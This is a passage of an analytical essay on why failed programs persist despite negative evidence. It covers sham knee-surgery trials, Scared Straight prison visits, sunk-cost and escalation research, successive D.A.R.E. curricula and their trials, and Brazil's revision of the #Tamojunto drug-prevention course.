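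Two years later, on a scale where 100 is the worst pain, the average score was 53.7 after lavage, 51.4 after debridement and 51.6 after the sham. Neither real operation relieved pain or improved movement more than the sham did at any point. American surgeons were performing more than 650,000 of these operations a year at about $5,000 each, or about $3.25 billion a year. That is several times the highest estimate for D.A.R.E., and much of it went to the surgeons and their hospitals.

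Many orthopedic surgeons objected to the trial because nearly all its patients were men, one surgeon had done every operation, and 44% of eligible patients had declined to take part. The surgeons' societies also argued that good surgeons operate for mechanical problems, such as a knee that catches or locks, and not for arthritis pain alone. These were legitimate questions about how far the result applied, but raising them also protected a large part of the profession's work.

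Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, accepted some of this argument. By 2004 it had stopped paying for lavage alone, and for debridement in patients who had only pain or whose arthritis was severe. It let its regional contractors decide other cases. In 2008, Alexandra Kirkley and colleagues published a second trial, which found that surgery added no benefit to physical therapy and drugs.

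David Howard and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2012 that the rate of debridement and lavage in Florida fell by 47% between 2001 and 2010. National surveys, however, show that knee arthroscopy as a whole rose by 49% between 1996 and 2006, even as operations for arthritis declined. By 2006, about half of all knee arthroscopies were for a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. Part of that growth came before the 2002 trial, and many of the tears were genuine injuries. But older people with arthritis often have a torn meniscus as well, so a surgeon could sometimes perform much the same operation under a different diagnosis. The surveys can't show how often this happened.

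The political scientists Alan Gerber and Eric Patashnik used the case in *Sham Surgery* (2006) to explain why governments do so little about ineffective treatments. The main problem, they argue, is that no one leads the opposition to these treatments. A politician who challenges a common operation risks a fight with doctors, whom voters trust, and can expect little credit from patients who never learn that they avoided a useless procedure. Medical societies also strongly influence what counts as proper care. Gerber and Patashnik expanded this argument with Conor Dowling in *Unhealthy Politics* (2017).

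Their account works best for the years before 2002, when the operation became common without anyone in government insisting on a rigorous trial. It works less well afterward, because Medicare restricted payment within two years and use in Florida fell by nearly half, even though surgeons had an incentive to keep operating. An insurer pays for every operation, so its costs are concentrated. When one organization pays most of the bill and can refuse to pay, critics have a powerful ally.

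### A program with hardly any paid defenders

Scared Straight is harder to explain this way. The Maryland prison visits cost less than a dollar per participant, too little to support a lobby. No organization like D.A.R.E. America trained thousands of staff, owned a trademark or sought federal funding for prison visits. If organized interests keep failed programs going, these visits should have been easy to end.

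Most states that tried prison-visit programs like Scared Straight had apparently dropped them by 1988, while about three quarters of school districts still had D.A.R.E. more than a decade after the evidence against it appeared. This contrast fits the explanation that programs continue when people gain money from them, although the two programs differ in many other ways. But California's SQUIRES program ran for decades, and Illinois ordered new prison visits in 2003 with no sign that a paid lobby had asked for them.

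Prison visits do have a constituency under a definition that includes goodwill. Inmates gain a sense of purpose, sheriffs gain parents' gratitude, politicians gain a law to announce and, from 2011, a television channel gained viewers. But almost any program earns somebody's goodwill. If people can find a constituency for every surviving program once they look for one, the explanation can't be wrong and doesn't explain much. To make it useful, researchers have to identify who stands to gain, and how much, before anyone knows whether the program will last.

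The low cost may be a better explanation. The argument from concentrated gains depends on the balance between defenders and critics, so a program with weak defenders can survive if its critics are weaker. Ending a visit that costs a dollar a head saves too little money to fight over. The teenagers who offend because of it don't know that they would otherwise have stayed out of trouble, and their victims don't know either. That leaves a few criminologists opposing the program and a sympathetic sheriff defending it. Money and organization can explain the scale of D.A.R.E.'s defense, but a cheap program may need only a few supporters if nobody has a reason to stop it.

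## Sunk costs and escalating commitment

Some people defend a program because of what they have already put into it, even if they have little left to gain from it. A sunk cost is money, effort or reputation that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. The two often occur together, but a new manager can be swayed by money that a predecessor spent, and a manager who has spent little can still refuse to admit a mistake.

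In November 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Jeremiah Denton argued that stopping after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes this as an example of the sunk cost error, since the money was gone whether or not anyone finished the canal. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but a senator who wanted the canal for other reasons would use this argument only if he expected it to persuade people.

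### What past spending can and cannot justify

Suppose that a program has cost $10 million so far. Another year would cost $2 million and produce benefits worth $1 million.

| Choice | Already spent | Next year's cost | Next year's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −$10 million | 0 | 0 | −$10 million |
| Continue | −$10 million | −$2 million | +$1 million | −$11 million |

The $10 million is in both rows, so it can't make one choice better than the other. Stopping would still be better by $1 million if the program had already cost $10 billion.

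A program that should stop in its present form may still deserve another test. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open because later information may change what is best. Let one further trial cost $2 million and have a 20% chance of revealing a version worth $15 million after its own costs. The trial's expected value, in millions, is:

0.20 × 15 − 2 = 1

The trial is therefore worth running, but keeping the whole program open in the meantime would lose $1 million and cancel the gain.

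Option value should also shrink after a disappointment, so a manager who still quotes 20% after every failed trial is no longer reasoning from option value. Suppose the 20% came from a 25% chance that a good version exists and an 80% chance that the trial would detect it. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that a good version exists falls to about 6%, and an identical second trial has only a 5% chance of finding it. That second trial would cost $2 million and be worth $0.75 million.

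Past spending is sometimes informative. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by the economist Preston McAfee and colleagues that a larger investment often means success is closer. A half-dug tunnel, for example, needs less digging than a new one. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation reasoned similarly when it paid for a new D.A.R.E. course. According to Berman and Fox, its vice president considered D.A.R.E.'s officer training "one of the best training systems we had seen." The training network was still useful, regardless of what it had cost to build.

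Closing a program can cost money. Suppose a program will cost $2 million next year and produce $1 million in benefits, but $1.5 million of the cost is rent it owes even if it shuts. Closing now loses $1.5 million, while running for another year loses $1 million, so it makes sense to continue until the lease ends. But if closing would cost the same in any year, waiting only postpones that cost.

Protecting a reputation for reliability can also be a reason to continue a failing program. Contractors may charge more to a city that keeps abandoning half-finished projects, and schools may hesitate to join its next project. This justifies continuing only if the future goodwill is worth more than the future losses. It is a poor reason to keep a program that harms children, because few partners would think better of a city for keeping it.

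### The founding experiments

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they ran an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. Other students read that the company had not started the project but could spend its last $1 million developing such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) would have done so.

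This comparison does not separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being near completion, since spending $1 million to finish a $10 million plane may look like a better deal than buying a plane that costs $1 million in total. To check this, Arkes and Blumer raised the price of the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed to fund it. But those students were asked to approve ten times as much new spending as the students who were finishing a plane. Neither comparison held both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost constant.

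Another scenario has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the expensive trip. In a later version, the trips were prizes, so the students had spent nothing, but 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the one worth $100. Most of the apparent sunk-cost effect may therefore come from people treating a high price as a sign of quality.

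In the clearest scenario, a student had bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and one for $5, but could eat only one and had to throw the other away. Twenty-one students chose to eat the $5 dinner, two chose the $3 dinner and 66 had no preference. Price could not indicate quality because the dinners were identical, so the 21 probably wanted to avoid waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later repeated three of Arkes's studies on avoiding waste and reproduced the results of two.

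Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. They randomly assigned buyers of a theater season ticket to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, and analyzed the attendance of 54 buyers. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The early result is weak because it depends on a one-sided test, and neither difference would be significant with the usual two-sided test.

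One explanation for the effect is that each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing *x* million dollars feels as bad as √*x*, and that a manager can spend $1 million on a project with a 10% chance of returning $9 million. On average the project loses money. Yet for a manager who has already lost $10 million:

- stopping feels as bad as √10 = 3.16
- continuing feels as bad as 0.9 × √11 + 0.1 × √2 = 3.13

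The manager continues because continuing feels slightly better than stopping. A manager who hasn't lost anything yet would turn the project down, because the dread of a 90% chance of losing the first million far outweighs the appeal of a small chance of a gain.

Barry Staw tested the role of personal responsibility in 1976, with about 240 business students playing a financial executive. Some students chose which of a company's two product divisions would get $10 million, while others read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

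### How well the results have held up

In about 100 comparisons from research up to 2013, money already spent shifted people's decisions by about half a standard deviation on average. For decisions to continue a project, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If half of people would continue a project that nobody had yet put money into, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two-thirds. Familiarity with economics doesn't reliably reduce the effect.

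The sunk cost effect seems to weaken with time after a purchase, as the theater result suggests. In decisions to continue a project, however, it was strongest when a long time separated the first investment from the next. If that is true outside the laboratory, long-running programs could be especially hard to end.

Most of these experiments asked people, often students, what they would do in imaginary situations. Results from actual behavior are less consistent. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water-purification product at different prices and found no sign that those who paid more used it more. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) cites work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect in a behavioral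 task.

Staw's responsibility effect has been harder to reproduce. Białek and colleagues gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice. The researchers left out a step they considered irrelevant, in which Staw's students justified that choice in writing, but defending a decision might help commit people to it.

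*Escalation bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. Past spending probably influences many people's hypothetical choices, but the evidence that personal responsibility makes them invest more is much weaker.

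### Whether sunk costs explain persistence

Past spending, however large, explains why a program continues only if the people in charge put in something they can't recover and that investment itself made them want to go on. They must still be in charge when the bad results arrive, or their successors must feel bound by what they did. It must also be true that they would have stopped the program without the investment.

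Money already spent is unlikely to explain continued support for prison visits, which cost very little. Illinois had no existing program in Chicago to abandon when it ordered new tours there. D.A.R.E. cost far more, but much of that was officers' time, a new expense each year that a department could save by stopping. Only earlier spending, such as on training and materials, was sunk.

Careers, identity and public endorsements are more likely to keep people committed to a failing program. Berman and Fox report that by 2009, four consecutive presidents had proclaimed a National D.A.R.E. Day over 18 years. A mayor who has praised a program in front of schoolchildren can't take the praise back, and ending the program may look like admitting that the praise was wrong. Glenn Levant seems to have been personally attached to D.A.R.E., which his colleague Jim McGiveney called "his baby."

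But that is one colleague's opinion. Levant also had a position and an organization to protect, and he may have sincerely believed in the course. In 2001 he told The New York Times, "I'm not saying it was effective", though he called it "state of the art when we launched it." His attachment evidently didn't stop him from accepting a new curriculum.

Programs also outlast the people who started them. By 2009 Levant no longer led D.A.R.E. America, but most school districts still had the program. California's SQUIRES had been running for nearly half a century by 2013, so its founders had almost certainly retired. Successors may still feel committed to a program, since people can be influenced by what others have spent. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Nobody has shown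 that earlier spending influenced the founders' successors at SQUIRES.

In medicine, the investment that makes stopping painful may be a doctor's own record, because accepting that a treatment was harmful can mean accepting that one has harmed patients. There is some evidence of sunk-cost reasoning among doctors, who have continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not start for another patient with identical symptoms. Yet doctors who had prescribed menopausal hormones for years cut back quickly after the trial, so a large personal investment doesn't always prevent people from stopping.

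### Telling sunk costs from self-interest and belief

A director who rejects a trial's negative result may be defending past choices, protecting a job or expressing an honest opinion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare directors who differ in only one of these respects.

| Possible cause | Directors to compare | Who should hold on longer |
|---|---|---|
| Past investment | Those who chose the program and those who inherited it | Those who chose it |
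| Self-interest | Those who would lose money or standing if it closed and those who would not | Those with more to lose |
| Sincere belief | Those who thought well of the program before the trial and those who did not | Those who thought well of it |

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments comparing participants who were responsible for a choice with participants who were not. Those responsible liked the choice more, and this preference explained why they invested more in it. Responsibility had no further effect once preference was controlled for. Participants who had not made the choice but preferred it behaved much like those who had made it.

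A founder may persist mainly because people tend to choose programs they believe in, but investing in a program can also produce that belief. In Arkes and Blumer's aircraft scenario, students whose company had already spent money on the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among students whose company had not. A program director's confidence could likewise be sincere and still result partly from money already spent.

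No study appears to have separated these causes for D.A.R.E., prison visits or a medical practice that trials contradicted. Berman and Fox describe interviews in which officials who kept D.A.R.E. cited current benefits, such as better relations between police and schools, or said their own version was better than most. These answers are some evidence that sunk costs were not the reason, although few officials would tell an interviewer that they kept a program to avoid embarrassment.

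Even the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the "Concorde fallacy" its name, is an uncertain example of the sunk cost fallacy. The British government privately regarded the plane as a commercial disaster but faced legal and political obstacles to leaving the project. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that politicians and officials had an interest in continuing, even though the country did not. Sleesman, who co-wrote a review of research on escalation, describes an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. He emphasizes that such cases often involve excessive positivity, which is closer to mistaken belief than to a reluctance to waste money.

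### Replacing the person who made the decision

If people persist because they made the original choice, a person who didn't make it should find it easier to stop. Staw and Jerry Ross recommended in 1987 that organizations replace managers partway through a project or assign the first and later decisions to different people. They also suggested reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, to reduce their need to rescue it.

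*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an engineering firm. Each imagined managing a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a client who would probably choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 gave a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000, so it would lose $20,000 on average. Some participants read that they had approved the budget, and others read that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the earlier decision as good judgment to some participants and poor judgment to others.

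| Who approved the budget | Earlier decision described as | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgment | 68% (21 of 31) |
| The participant | Poor judgment | 31% (9 of 29) |
| A predecessor | Good judgment | 39% (11 of 28) |
| A predecessor | Poor judgment | 50% (15 of 30) |

Overall, 50% of the managers originally responsible for the budget continued, compared with 45% of their replacements, so replacing managers made little difference. Reassurance had the opposite of its intended effect, but replacing a manager who had received it seemed to help. After criticism, replacements were more likely to continue than the original managers, though that difference could be chance.

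One imaginary decision is too little evidence for Dunegan and colleagues' conclusion that an organization might do better to keep its managers and describe disappointing results harshly. The evidence is weaker still because the researchers also worded the two options differently in the reassuring and critical versions. In a real organization, harsh criticism might also lead managers to hide bad results.

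Later tests haven't settled the matter. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, reports mixed results from a 2022 study of changing who is responsible. Another proposal is to hold managers accountable for how they make decisions as well as for the results. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed attempt to reproduce the original evidence for this kind of approach.

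The best evidence from real organizations comes from banks, whose managers must decide when to give up on bad loans. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that turnover among senior managers predicted larger write-offs. This fits the idea that newcomers find it easier to admit a loss. But newcomers also benefit from writing off loans quickly, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and start with cleaner accounts.

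A replacement decision-maker also brings past experience. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later decisions differently from having abandoned a promising one. A school superintendent who inherits D.A.R.E. may have no stake in the original decision but may remember closing another program too soon.

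## Revising or renaming a program instead of ending it

Instead of closing a failed program or keeping it unchanged, officials who inherit it can revise its content, for example by rewriting the lessons or finding different people to teach them. They can also rename it, or defend it by a different aim once it has failed at its stated one, which is called goal substitution.

The old evidence still applies to a program that has only changed its name, because participants go through the same thing as before. If the program has a new purpose, the old findings are still true, but the argument is now about an outcome that the trials may not have measured. If the content is new, it is harder to tell whether the old evidence applies, since a course with different lessons may well have different effects.

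### When old findings stop applying

A negative result should still count against a revised program unless the revision removes whatever caused the failure. Under this rule, a manager couldn't clear a program's record merely by editing a worksheet, but people could still repair a program that failed. The rule is hard to apply to prison visits because nobody knows why they backfire.

Earlier failures also remain informative about whatever the revision leaves in place. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no short course taught by police to whole classes can reduce drug use, whatever the lessons contain. If such courses can work, suppose that each new version has a 40% chance of succeeding. After *n* versions have failed in reliable trials, the chance that the next one works is:

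0.4 × 0.6ⁿ ÷ (0.6ⁿ + 1)

This gives 20% for the first version, 15% for the second and 11% for the third. The inputs are invented, but the chance will fall from one version to the next whenever the versions share something that might be at fault.

If new instructors and younger pupils change a course so much that its past bad results no longer apply, its past good results should not count either. A program revised that much is untested, and its managers still have to show that it works.

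Researchers don't always use content to decide whether a revised program counts as a new one. In *Methodological characteristics of evaluative studies of drug prevention programs in Brazil*, a review of 56 publications, Schneider, Thurow and colleagues (2025) counted the revised versions of two programs as new programs. Both had added "2.0" to their names. But they counted PROERD, the Brazilian version of D.A.R.E., as a single program even though it had switched to an entirely different curriculum.

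### Take Charge of Your Life

D.A.R.E.'s first major replacement for its original course came out of meetings with researchers in 1998, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded it with nearly $14 million. The new course, Take Charge of Your Life, had ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth. According to CrimeSolutions, it used group discussion and role-play, and presented national survey data to correct the belief that "everybody does it." The revision addressed the main criticism of the original course, that officers lectured too much. Police officers with D.A.R.E. training still taught the lessons.

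Early results on pupils' attitudes were encouraging. For the main test, *The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study* (Sloboda, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) randomly assigned 83 school clusters in six metropolitan areas, from Los Angeles to Newark. Each cluster consisted of a high school and the middle schools that feed it. The course went to 41 clusters, and 42 served as controls. The researchers enrolled 19,529 seventh graders and analyzed data from 17,320 of them.

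By 11th grade, pupils from the schools with the course were significantly more likely to report drinking, getting drunk and smoking in the past 30 days. They also reported more binge drinking in the past two weeks. Marijuana use did not differ significantly.

The harm appeared mainly among pupils who were not using these substances in seventh grade, and mostly among white pupils. Pupils who already used marijuana in seventh grade did better with the course than without it. Sloboda and colleagues concluded that schools should not give the course to everyone. The benefit for marijuana users is a reason to test the course on them separately, but it is weaker evidence than the overall result because the researchers compared several subgroups and few children use marijuana at that age.

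The evidence of harm has weak points too. Among pupils who were not using substances at the start, the two groups differed significantly in recent drinking but not in drinking over the past 12 months. The analysis included 10,028 pupils from the schools with the course but only 7,292 from the control schools, so different kinds of families may have agreed to take part in each group. However, the groups were similar at the start, and the trial was far larger than any of the original curriculum. Its results do not support the idea that D.A.R.E. needed only better lessons.

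*The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings* reports that 6,069 pupils from the same research project rated police instructors more favorably than other instructors. A school that judged the course by its pupils' opinions of the teaching would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### keepin' it REAL

D.A.R.E. then chose another curriculum, keepin' it REAL. The capital letters stand for four ways to turn down drugs: refuse, explain, avoid and leave. According to Scientific American's *The New D.A.R.E. Program*, D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers picked it from a federal register of more than 200 programs with supporting evidence. Middle schools that taught D.A.R.E. had to begin switching in 2009, and by 2013 D.A.R.E. had told elementary schools to use a version for younger children.

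This was a more promising choice than writing another course from scratch. The communications researchers Michael Hecht and Michelle Miller-Day had developed the curriculum from interviews with 300 young people. In 2003 they and their colleagues reported that, among about 6,000 pupils surveyed several times over two years, those who took the course used less alcohol, tobacco and marijuana than those who did not. Two researchers who had criticized the old D.A.R.E. approved of the change, and one of them, Richard Clayton, had by then joined its board.

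But the favorable results came from a different age group and different instructors. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program* (Gusmoes, Garcia-Cerde and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developers designed the course for seventh graders and their regular teachers. Trials of seventh-grade versions in the United States, Mexico, Guatemala and Spain also had good results.

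| | Version with the main evidence | D.A.R.E.'s elementary version |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Seventh graders | Mainly fifth graders |
| Instructors | Classroom teachers | Police officers |
| Emphasis | Turning down drugs | Decisions, communication and responsibility |
| US trial measuring drug use | Favorable | None published by 2022 |

The only randomized trial of an earlier fifth-grade version of the program found that substance use rose significantly over three years, and the developers recommended continuing only with seventh graders. They later helped D.A.R.E. write a new elementary course. That course might work better, but the seventh-grade results can't show that it does.

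### The Greensboro evaluation

In 2018 D.A.R.E. America hired the University of North Carolina at Greensboro and the company Prevention Strategies to evaluate the elementary course. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* reports the results of that study, which began with 6,122 fifth graders in nine states. The pandemic closed schools, and only 1,486 pupils (24%) completed usable surveys a year after the first survey.

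The evaluators had recruited 12 control schools, but too few of their pupils took part and stayed in the study for the comparison. Instead, the evaluators created a "virtual control" for each D.A.R.E. pupil, a computer-generated case whose chance of drinking depended on the pupil's age and initial attitudes. They used data from 25 earlier studies to predict how those attitudes would change with age.

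| Drank alcohol in the past 30 days | D.A.R.E. pupils | Virtual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lessons | 1.65% | 2.42% |
| Right after the lessons | 1.77% | 4.82% |
| One year after the first survey | 1.77% | 9.67% |

Drinking among the D.A.R.E. pupils hardly changed. Nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from the model's forecast that drinking would quadruple within a year without the course. That forecast is doubtful because the model overestimated drinking by almost half even before the first lesson, and because the correlation between attitudes and drinking was much weaker among these pupils (−0.15) than in the older data (−0.52).

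The follow-up took place during a pandemic, when many 11-year-olds were at home with their parents and may have had fewer chances to drink. Researchers could not use the virtual controls to separate the effect of the course from the effect of staying home. Real control pupils would have made this possible because they would have lived through the same lockdowns.

D.A.R.E. America made stronger claims than the published results support. Its report *An Evaluation of the “D.A.R.E.: keepin’ it REAL” Elementary School Program* (2022) claims a "long-term reduction" in several behaviors, including smoking, based on a survey four months after the program. According to the later published paper, too few pupils smoked for the evaluators to estimate an effect. D.A.R.E. America also called the course "entirely successful in preventing marijuana use." No pupil reported using marijuana either before the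 lessons or right after them, so those surveys could not show whether the course prevented any use.

The lead evaluator's later work raises a further doubt about D.A.R.E.'s current course, which concentrates on skills. In *Skill vs. Disposition*, Hansen and McNeal (2025) compared two versions of another prevention course, one of which added lessons on decision-making, goals and refusing drugs. They concluded that courses work by keeping pupils' attitudes and commitments against drug use strong, and that teaching skills is less likely to help. The study is not conclusive, because it had only 630 pupils and no random assignment.

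### The results from Brazil

The closest thing to a randomized trial of the new D.A.R.E. comes from Brazil. Military police there teach PROERD, a Portuguese translation of D.A.R.E.'s version of keepin' it REAL, in about 40% of schools. In 2019 researchers randomly assigned public schools in São Paulo to receive PROERD or no program, in one trial with 1,727 fifth graders and another with 2,303 seventh graders. The officers had completed 80 hours of training under D.A.R.E. America's guidance.

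Nine months after the first survey, the researchers found no evidence that PROERD had reduced drug use in either grade. According to Schneider and colleagues, seventh graders who were already binge drinking were more likely to continue if they had taken the course. The course also seemed to make seventh graders more willing to smoke in the future and to accept marijuana, and it slightly weakened fifth graders' decision-making skills. PROERD did improve pupils' experience of school.

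These harms are less certain than the lack of benefit because they involve secondary measures or a subgroup, and the researchers examined many of both. Still, the Brazilian trials give no reason to think police can reproduce the good results teachers obtained.

Gusmoes and colleagues tested whether PROERD's poor results could be due to how the officers taught it, using forms that the officers filled in after each lesson. They counted a class as high-fidelity if the officer had delivered at least 80% of the planned activities without changing them. In seventh grade, 29% of pupils in high-fidelity classes had drunk alcohol in the past six months, compared with 25% in other PROERD classes and 26% in schools without the program. The researchers also found no effect of fidelity on drug use. The officers reported on their own teaching, so the forms may overstate how closely they followed the manual.

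Another defense is that a course translated from American English needs more adaptation for Brazilian schools. That is plausible, and it limits how much we can learn from the trials about D.A.R.E. in the United States. But an earlier, nonrandomized study also found no effect when PROERD still used the old D.A.R.E. curriculum. Although the program failed under both curricula, Schneider and colleagues recommend that governments and schools ask for a redesign rather than close it.

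### D.A.R.E. in 2026

D.A.R.E. is still operating, but its initials now stand for "Define, Assess, Respond and Evaluate," according to *D.A.R.E. evolves its drug prevention curriculum to address new youth challenges* (Franchi, 2026). These are steps in making a decision, and the new wording no longer mentions drugs. The organization has kept its name, so it benefits from decades of publicity and can still describe the course as new.

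Some communities are bringing D.A.R.E. back. In Douglas County, Illinois, the sheriff restored it once the office had enough staff, and WAND, a local television station, reported in 2026 that the program had reached every school in the county within two years. Private donors pay for it. The sheriff said officers don't discuss substance abuse until the fifth or sixth week, so that children learn to make decisions first. A principal said the school's vape detectors were going off less often. The course might be the reason, but nobody compared the school with others. The sheriff also hopes children will come to trust the police, which is a different aim from preventing drug use.

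The revisions kept D.A.R.E. alive, but it appears to be much smaller nationally than it was. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* repeats the organization's claim that 26 million American children had taken part by 2007. The Greensboro evaluators wrote in 2023 that more than 6,000 police agencies taught about 1.2 million pupils in over 10,000 US communities, with roughly 3 million more pupils abroad each year. The two US figures may not count the same thing, but different definitions are unlikely to fully explain a difference of more than 20 to 1.

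Each revision also made the evidence out of date. Evaluating Take Charge of Your Life required five years of follow-up, and D.A.R.E. began introducing a different course the same year the results appeared. If a program's managers replace each failed version with an untested one, they can always truthfully say that nobody has shown the current version to be ineffective. Funders could prevent this by requiring a good trial before a new version spreads, as Brazil's health ministry did with another program.

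### How Brazil repaired #Tamojunto

In 2013 the ministry adapted Unplugged, a 12-lesson European course that teachers give to young teenagers. A trial in seven European countries had found that it reduced drunkenness and frequent marijuana use. The ministry's version, #Tamojunto, put more emphasis on avoiding the harms of drinking than on not drinking. A lesson about alcohol no longer told pupils not to drink at their age and now asked why some people drink without getting drunk.

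Sanchez, Valente and colleagues tested the course in 72 schools in six cities (*Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto in Brazil*). Nine months after the first survey, pupils who had not previously drunk alcohol were 30% more likely to have started if they were in the program (interval 13% to 49%). By 21 months, 52.1% of those in the program had started, compared with 47.7% in the control schools. However, the course seemed to discourage inhalant use, which 15.8% of its pupils began, compared with 19.6% of the controls.

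In 2017 the ministry hired outside consultants to find out what had gone wrong, and they identified the changes to the alcohol lessons as a likely cause. The ministry restored the European text in 2018 and gave the course a new look and name, #Tamojunto2.0. The trial plan, *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2019), states that the new version needed its own evaluation before it could become national policy. The ministry paid for the trial, and a separate university team ran it.

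*A cluster randomized controlled trial* reports the results. Sanchez, Valente and colleagues studied 5,208 eighth graders in 73 schools during 2019, using the same questionnaire as before.

| Outcome after nine months | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Binge drinking in the past month (main outcome) | 0.93 | 0.76–1.15 |
| Starting to drink alcohol | 0.78 | 0.64–0.96 |
| Starting to smoke | 0.86 | 0.67–1.10 |
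| Starting to use marijuana | 0.95 | 0.71–1.26 |
| Starting to use inhalants | 0.98 | 0.77–1.24 |

The revised course did not show a benefit on its main outcome. The drop in first drinking was the only significant result among ten outcomes in the main analysis, and if those outcomes were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be 40%. But the old version had done harm on first drinking, so the researchers had a particular reason to look at it. The two versions' intervals also lie on opposite sides of "no difference." The revision probably removed the harm, but there is only modest evidence that the course now does much good.

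Even here, the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Teachers in the second trial received more information about alcohol's effects on the adolescent brain and more encouragement to stress not drinking. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the new training, rather than the new lessons, might explain the result. To separate the two effects, they would have had to test both versions in the same trial. This uncertainty mattered less for the ministry's immediate decision, since the ministry could adopt the lessons and the training together. A quarter of the pupils also missed the follow-up.

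D.A.R.E. also paid attention to its critics and allowed a large trial of Take Charge of Your Life. The two organizations differed more in how they handled the next version. The ministry tested the revised course before expanding it nationally, while D.A.R.E. sent keepin' it REAL to elementary schools five years before it commissioned an evaluation there.

### A gentler prison tour in Athens, Georgia

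In May 2026, 11 children aged 9 to 15 walked through a prison in Athens, Georgia, in a line with their hands behind their backs. They saw a dormitory and a solitary confinement cell, then heard from a man serving a 30-year sentence. AJC's *Beyond the Bars* (2026) states, "This isn't Scared Straight," and describes the sergeant leading the tour as stern but respectful. While the children were inside, a chaplain taught their parents to listen more and punish less. The organizers stay in touch with families afterward and connect them with other help.

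The newspaper's description is accurate about the tone, but a milder tone is not enough to set the old findings aside, as the bad result of the 1967 Michigan tour shows. The seven pooled trials included a variety of programs, so they allow a rough forecast for an eighth. Allowing for real differences between programs as well as for chance, the 95% range for the logarithm of a new program's odds ratio is:

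0.54 ± 2.57 × √(0.093 + 0.046)

The first number under the root is the estimated variation in true effects between programs, and the second is the uncertainty in their average. The calculation gives an odds ratio between about 0.7 and 4.5, and roughly a 10% chance that the new program reduces offending at all. This forecast is crude because it rests on only seven small trials, and it applies only if the new program resembles the old ones.

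The work with parents is the strongest reason to think that Athens is different. If that work helps, the whole program could do good even though the prison tour does harm. A trial that compared the full program with nothing would not separate the two effects, so researchers should also randomly assign some families to receive the parents' sessions and later support but not the tour. If children in that group offended less than those who also took the tour, the organizers would know to drop it.

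Such a trial would be feasible but slow. Suppose that 30% of the children would offend without the tour and 42% would offend with it, as the pooled estimate suggests. Researchers would need about 250 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Athens takes up to 14 children a month, so it would need about a year and a half of full sessions to fill the tour group. If only 10% would offend without the tour, which may be more realistic for younger children, each group would need about 530 children, and filling the tour group would take more than three years. Several counties could run the trial together. Ruling out a smaller harm would require more children.

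The evidence from Athens so far can't replace a trial. Robberies in the county fell by nearly three-quarters between 2021 and 2025, but crime was falling across the country, and a program with at most 168 places a year could hardly have caused a drop that large. A 9-year-old who cried during the inmate's talk said afterward that he wanted to be good to his mother. He probably meant it, but boys on the earlier prison visits also said that the experience had changed them. Until they have better evidence, the organizers could keep the parents' sessions and the later support but drop the tour, the only part with a record of doing harm.

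## When it is reasonable to continue despite negative results

Some people who keep a program after bad results know the evidence and have reasons that deserve an answer. In *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation*, Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss (2005) asked why American school districts kept D.A.R.E. after trials had found that it did not reduce drug use. Carol Weiss, who had studied how officials use research for decades, expected to find that the districts weren't paying attention to the research.

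### What 16 school districts knew

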